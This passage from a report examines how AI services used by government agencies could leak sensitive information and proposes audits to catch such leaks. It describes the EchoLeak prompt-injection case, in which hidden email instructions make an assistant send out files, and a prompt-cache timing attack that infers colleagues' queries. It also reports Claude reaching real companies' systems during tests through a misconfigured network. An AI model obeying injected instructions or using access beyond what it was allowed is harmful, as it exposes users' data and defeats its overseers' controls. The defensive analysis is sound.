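A commercial model can also contain government information that never passed through a government deployment. Developers train commercial and government versions on the same web text, so a sensitive record that reaches the web may end up in both versions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a cleaned collection of web pages that Google used to train language models. C4 contained about 34 million tokens from sites ending in .mil, the US military's domain. The pages were public, but a file posted on such a site by mistake could be collected in the same way. In 2025 the security company Truffle Security searched one snapshot of Common Crawl, the web archive from which many training sets draw, and found nearly 12,000 passwords and access keys that still worked. One key appeared about 57,000 times, and models are most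 likely to memorise secrets that are repeated.

Governments themselves published some of the private records in these collections. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the emails of the energy company Enron in 2003 while investigating the company. Roughly half a million of them later circulated as a research data set and went into the Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models that Maricato tested.

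Filters remove some sensitive material before training, but they work best on things with a recognisable form, such as keys and telephone numbers. They may miss a leaked intelligence report because it looks like ordinary prose. Under Executive Order 13526, a leaked document stays classified after somebody posts it online, so a commercial model could hold text that is still officially secret even without a security failure on a government network.

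This makes outward leaks harder to identify. If a public chatbot states how much fuel the port holds, the figure might come from the analyst's upload, a leaked file on the web or a lucky guess. An investigator would have to know when the figure first appeared online and when the company collected its training data.

### The public record

As of early December 2026, no public case appears to exist of a commercial model revealing information from a government deployment. The CISA documents were entered into a public service, but nobody has reported that the service later revealed them. The private Grok conversations in Google's search results came from Grok's public service, not from a model's weights.

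This record is only weak evidence that the barriers work. GenAI.mil has been open for a year, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it only at the end of August, so few commercial models could yet have trained on anything from it. An outsider who saw the fuel figure in a chatbot's answer would have no reason to think it was secret. The analyst might recognise it, but her agency would have strong reasons not to confirm it publicly. A few small leaks could easily go unnoticed, though a large one, with long passages from many government files, would be more likely to attract attention.

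### An audit that could answer the question

The government could adapt the planted-secret test for a single trained model to also show which route the information took. Officials would put different random nine-digit reference numbers into conversations, feedback comments, test sets and briefings, and testers would try to recover them from the company's next commercial model. A blind guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a given number, so even one match would be hard to attribute to chance. If the number came from a feedback comment, testers would know to check how feedback is handled.

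The test would be more sensitive if the company let testers see the model's word probabilities. They could then check whether the planted numbers ranked higher on average than similar numbers that officials had never used, which would reveal traces too faint to show up in an answer. The GSA's final clause reserves the right to run automated assessments of the models it buys for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which might cover such a test.

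A negative result wouldn't prove that the company had used no government data, because a model can train on a number without memorising it, so auditors would also need the company's training records. An independent auditor with security clearances could compute digital fingerprints of short passages from government conversations and compare them with fingerprints of the text in the company's training sets, without showing the conversations to the company or the training sets to the government. This would detect copied passages but not rewritten ones, so the auditor should also list every file, set of weights and test set that left the government environment, and who approved each one.

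The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be a natural choice for independent checks. GAO has already examined how agencies buy AI, and its report mentions concern about obtaining the necessary data rights. The GSA's clause requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley, but they can report only the violations they notice, so their reports are no substitute for independent checks.

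The Pentagon could publish the contract terms on training, feedback, test sets and tuned weights without waiting for an audit. A sentence forbidding a company to train on military data gives an adversary nothing useful. Outsiders currently can't be sure which text is in force. When The Intercept asked about the document on OpenAI's "Mission Models", a government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said that it was not the final version. Published terms would show what the companies have agreed to. If two or three successive commercial models then output none of the planted numbers, and the auditor found no government text in their training sets, that would be good evidence that outward leaks are a small risk.

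## Whether barriers in shared services hold

An agency that keeps secrets out of a model's weights must rely on the systems around the model to protect them. The proof that a frozen model with permission-aware retrieval leaks nothing assumes that the software works as designed and that hidden material doesn't affect response times. Both assumptions have failed in commercial AI services since 2023, usually for ordinary reasons such as a programming error.

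### Response times and the prompt cache

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first word of an answer. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. These depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same keys and values for that text. Services therefore store them in a key-value (KV) cache. When a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one, the service reuses the stored numbers and processes only the rest. This saves a lot of work because many prompts begin with the same instructions or the same long document.

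Reuse also makes the answer start sooner, and any user can measure the difference. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. If tenants share a cache, one who gets a fast answer can infer that another recently sent the same text.

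Suppose a naval staff uses a standard form to ask its assistant about ports, with the port's name near the top and 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions below it. An officer outside the compartment who knows the form fills in a port's name and sends it. If the staff recently asked about that port, his prompt matches theirs through the end of the instructions, and the answer starts quickly. If they didn't, the match ends at the name and the model has to process everything after it, so the answer takes longer to start. He can use this difference to find out which port they are interested in without seeing any of their files.

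Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies that sell access to models. To check for sharing between customers, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent from another. They timed 250 of these partly repeated prompts and 250 entirely new ones. Let F₁(t) be the share of repeated prompts that received an answer within time t, and F₂(t) the share of new ones. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

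D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]

Without caching, D should be close to zero. With n timings of each kind, the probability that chance alone produces a gap of D or more is roughly e^(−nD²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below one in 100 million, which for n = 250 means D must be at least 0.27.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 companies, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five companies made changes, such as stopping cache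 sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model.

Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct other people's prompts word by word. One extra cached token made too little difference to the response time, and each guess entered the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements. Other teams have reconstructed prompts in controlled settings, but Gu's team doubts that one such attack would work in practice, partly because it ran without network delays.

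Matching cached text in blocks gives an agency only limited protection, because its prompts are often predictable. Addagada points out that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, now uses blocks of 16 tokens by default. A block has about 10⁸³ possible contents, but someone who knows the form a prompt follows only has to guess what goes in the blank, and can check each guess with a single request.

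Gu and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate cache. They see a slight risk in sharing a cache within an organisation when some members know things that others should not. This is normal at the Pentagon. If GenAI.mil counted as one organisation, more than a million people could share a cache. Public descriptions of the service don't appear to cover how it divides its cache.

Separating caches is technically simple. The software labels each block of cached text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Addagada's design adds a secret value σ, different for each user, to the first hash:

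h₀ = H(σ, block₀) and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, blockⱼ)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so giving each user a different σ changes every hash and prevents one user's prompt from matching another's. An agency could instead derive σ from a user's set of compartments, so that prompts from colleagues with identical rights could still match.

Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that isolating caches increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45 per cent on a model with 14 billion weights at moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as load rose. Their alternative keeps one shared cache and detects when someone tries many different continuations of the same sensitive text. After too many attempts, it delays fast answers so that they look like slow ones. This helps protect secrets that take many guesses to find, but it doesn't hide the results of the first few attempts, so the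 officer with one port in mind would probably still get his answer.

Addagada proposes sharing the cache only for the standard opening of a prompt and separating it where the private text begins. He estimates that this keeps 93 per cent of the speed benefit if the first 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are standard, and 63 per cent if only the first 1,500 are. He measured the leak on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation. The design would work best for the naval form if the port's name came at the end.

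### Stored conversations

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that connected its servers to a temporary data store. The library matched each reply from the store to the next request in line. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user could receive it. A server change that morning had caused a surge in cancelled requests. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

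OpenAI quickly repaired the library and added a check that data from the store belonged to the user who requested it. The incident is old, but it happened without an attack and while the model was working normally. A similar error in a government service could show an official the title of a conversation from another compartment, and the title alone might name an operation.

Grok conversations appeared in Google's results in August 2025 through a sharing feature that was working as designed. When a user pressed the share button, the service created a web page that anyone with the address could open and search engines could index. Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations. Many users presumably thought they were sending a link to one person. A service can prevent this by making readers log in and checking their rights every time they open the page. An agency would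 need the same check for any shared project or file, because the person who shares it may not know which colleagues are cleared for everything in it.

### Assistants connected to documents

Connecting an assistant to email and files gives it more information to leak. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Aim Security had found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Office programs. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer the employee's question, it could follow the instructions and send information from the employee's files to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

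EchoLeak could work using only files that the employee was allowed to read. Copilot lacked a check on where the information went afterwards, the same weakness that Bhatt and colleagues illustrate with Bob's email to Alice. This check has to be outside the model, because the hidden instructions are aimed at the model. The software can limit the addresses an assistant can send information to, and can keep messages from strangers out of its context while it handles sensitive files. Both measures make the assistant less useful, since people also want help with email from strangers.

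A second Copilot fault affected emails labelled confidential. Customers can set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing these emails, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat summarised them if they were in a user's sent or draft folders. Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January 2026 and later deployed a fix. A notice for health service staff in England attributed the bug to a "code issue", according to TahawulTech, and the NHS told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed.

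According to DIGIT, Microsoft maintained that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorised to see". That defence is reasonable for an office concerned only with who reads an email. For an agency, restrictions on what an assistant may process can matter just as much. Officials might use them to keep a compartment's emails away from an assistant whose logs people outside the compartment can read. A summary may also lack the original's label, which makes it easier to forward to the wrong person. Better labelling would not have helped in this case, because the customers had labelled their emails correctly and the software did not apply the labels.

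### Engineers who maintain the service

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. To comply, Microsoft hired "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer abroad described a job, such as installing an update or reviewing logs, and the escort copied the engineer's commands into the government system. The systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

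The escorts often knew too little to judge the commands. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them told ProPublica. A former Microsoft engineer said an escort would not know if a program called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and a former vice president argued that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. ProPublica described an opportunity for espionage rather than a confirmed theft.

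Microsoft said it had described the escorts in documents it submitted for approval, but the Pentagon's IT agency didn't know about them until ProPublica asked. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Pentagon. The plan did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other government customers.

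Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work that July, and Hegseth ordered a review. New Pentagon rules in September 2025 banned staff based in China from its cloud systems, according to ProPublica. Engineers from other foreign countries may still work under escort unless the United States considers their country an adversary. Escorts must be technically qualified in the system, and logs must record the identities of the escort and engineer, the engineer's country and the commands run. The requirement for qualified escorts is probably the most important of these changes, and also the most expensive, because someone who can spot a malicious command could often do the engineer's job and would expect similar pay.

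### Access to the model

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. A small group in a private online forum began using it the day it was announced. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says one member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used his credentials and details from a data breach at the AI training company Mercor to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

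The Mercor breach came from a breach at another company, LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, says the Mythos leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract notice, and was reportedly still using the model two weeks later.

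Nobody has reported that the group obtained government information. A similar intruder in a government system would find no secrets in the weights of a frozen model, but could try to extract them from a model trained on classified reports.

Two months later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official told Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department. It followed a report that users could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

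No information leaked, and blocking everyone is the safe choice when a service can't tell its users apart, but Fable 5's legitimate users lost access for nearly three weeks. Access software can enforce a rule only if someone has verified the facts the rule depends on. US agencies mark some documents as closed to foreign nationals, so an assistant on a network shared with allies would need each user's nationality, as well as their clearance and compartments. The government checks these facts when it grants a clearance, but it still has to pass them to the AI service in a form the software can use, and update them when they change.

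### What a separate network would have prevented

A separate government cloud may still connect to the internet, unlike a disconnected network. The table shows how far each would have prevented these failures.

| Failure | Separate government cloud | Disconnected network |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt cache | Keeps out the public, not colleagues | Keeps out the public, not colleagues |
| ChatGPT conversation titles | Keeps out the public, not colleagues | Keeps out the public, not colleagues |
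| Grok conversations on Google | Yes, if the pages require a government login | Yes, though an internal search engine could still list them |
| EchoLeak | No, if the assistant reads outside email and can send data out | Keeps the data in, but imported documents can still contain hidden instructions |
| Copilot and confidential emails | No | No |
| Escorted engineers | No, this happened in government clouds | Only partly, since an escort could still type in an engineer's commands |
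| Mythos access | Only if outside contractors have no logins | Stops remote users, not a contractor on site |

Separation works best against outsiders, which supports Mehta's view that outward leaks are the smaller danger. It does little to stop leaks between colleagues, who are on the same side of the barrier.

Someone also has to check that a supposedly disconnected network has no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the test systems to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

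### The safeguards and their costs

Dedicated hardware gives each group its own computers. This prevents leaks through a shared cache or a mixed-up connection, even if nobody has found the flaw, as long as the groups don't share other software such as a conversation store. It doesn't prevent leaks caused by a misapplied label or an unqualified escort. The main drawback is idle chips. Suppose each of ten groups needs two servers on average, with a standard deviation of two, and the agency provides enough for two standard deviations above the average. With dedicated hardware, each group needs six servers, or 60 in all. If the groups' demands are independent, a shared pool has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2√10, or about 6.3, so it needs only about 33. Sharing saves less than this in a crisis, when many groups would be busy at once. Even so, agencies that were short of chips in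 May can hardly dedicate hardware to every compartment. Dedicated hardware makes the most sense for the Special Access Programs.

Separate caches on shared hardware cost far less than separate hardware, and they remove the timing leak that Gu and colleagues found. Other parts of the system are still shared, such as the kind of connection that failed at OpenAI in 2023. For most compartments, separate caches seem worthwhile because they hide what other offices are asking about and add a wait of only a fraction of a second.

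Access checks outside the model cover the largest share of these failures. OpenAI's 2023 repair was one such check, and a login on a shared page is another. These checks take little computing, but every part of the system that hands over information needs the user's identity. Addagada notes that the software running a model normally doesn't have the user's verified identity, so engineers have to pass it through from the login system. Each check is also software that can fail, as the Copilot labels did. A second, independent check as the answer leaves the system would catch some of those failures.

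Logging can show who saw what, but it can't stop a leak, and it creates another store of secrets. Anthropic decided to keep customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company has since introduced a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. An agency usually can't adopt zero retention because it has to keep its audit log. It could apply each compartment's access rules to that compartment's logs, but it would then need cleared reviewers for each one.

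Logs are also useful only if someone searches them properly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had reached real systems, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

Independent testing found the shared caches, which customers had no easy way to see. Even in its most expensive form, one of Gu and colleagues' tests on a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44. On a classified network, the testers' clearances would cost far more than the computing. Testing is less effective at finding arrangements such as the escorts, which an outsider sending prompts would never detect. To check these, an auditor has to ask who can run commands on the system and then watch them do it.

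### Tests that could settle the question

The planted reference numbers that could reveal outward leaks would also reveal sideways ones. Testers could give accounts with different access rights their own numbers on the service the agency uses, then try to make one account's number appear in another through searches, shared pages, summaries and logs. They should also plant documents containing harmless hidden instructions to send a number to an outside address or another account. Because the software is supposed to make these transfers impossible, a single success would show a fault.

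If no attempt succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because a rare fault can still matter on a large service. If the Pentagon's half a million near-daily users each send ten requests a day, a fault that misdirects one answer in a million would expose five answers a day. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million requests without a fault. A program can send that many, but the tests also have to include unusual conditions. The ChatGPT fault depended on cancelled requests, so testers should cancel requests in large numbers, overload the servers and change users' rights in the middle of a session.

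To check response times, testers could repeat Gu and colleagues' test between two accounts in different compartments. With 250 timings of each kind, the test would miss a gap smaller than 0.27. With 25,000, it would detect a gap of about 0.03 and cost less than $1,000 at the prices Gu and colleagues paid. Testers should use the agency's real forms as well as random letters, because predictable text makes the attack practical.

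To test the people involved, an auditor could ask a maintenance engineer to submit a harmless program with a misleading name and see whether the escort questions it. Testers could also check whether the login of a contractor whose job has ended still works. The agency would have to repeat all these tests after each significant update. Because new models may arrive every month, it should automate as many of the tests as it can.

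The agency could also use the results to decide what to buy. If reference numbers cross between accounts in normal use, the agency should move its most sensitive compartments to dedicated hardware until the company has found the cause. If the tests find only a difference in response times, separate caches would be enough. If the software passes but the escorts fail, the agency should spend the money on better-qualified staff.
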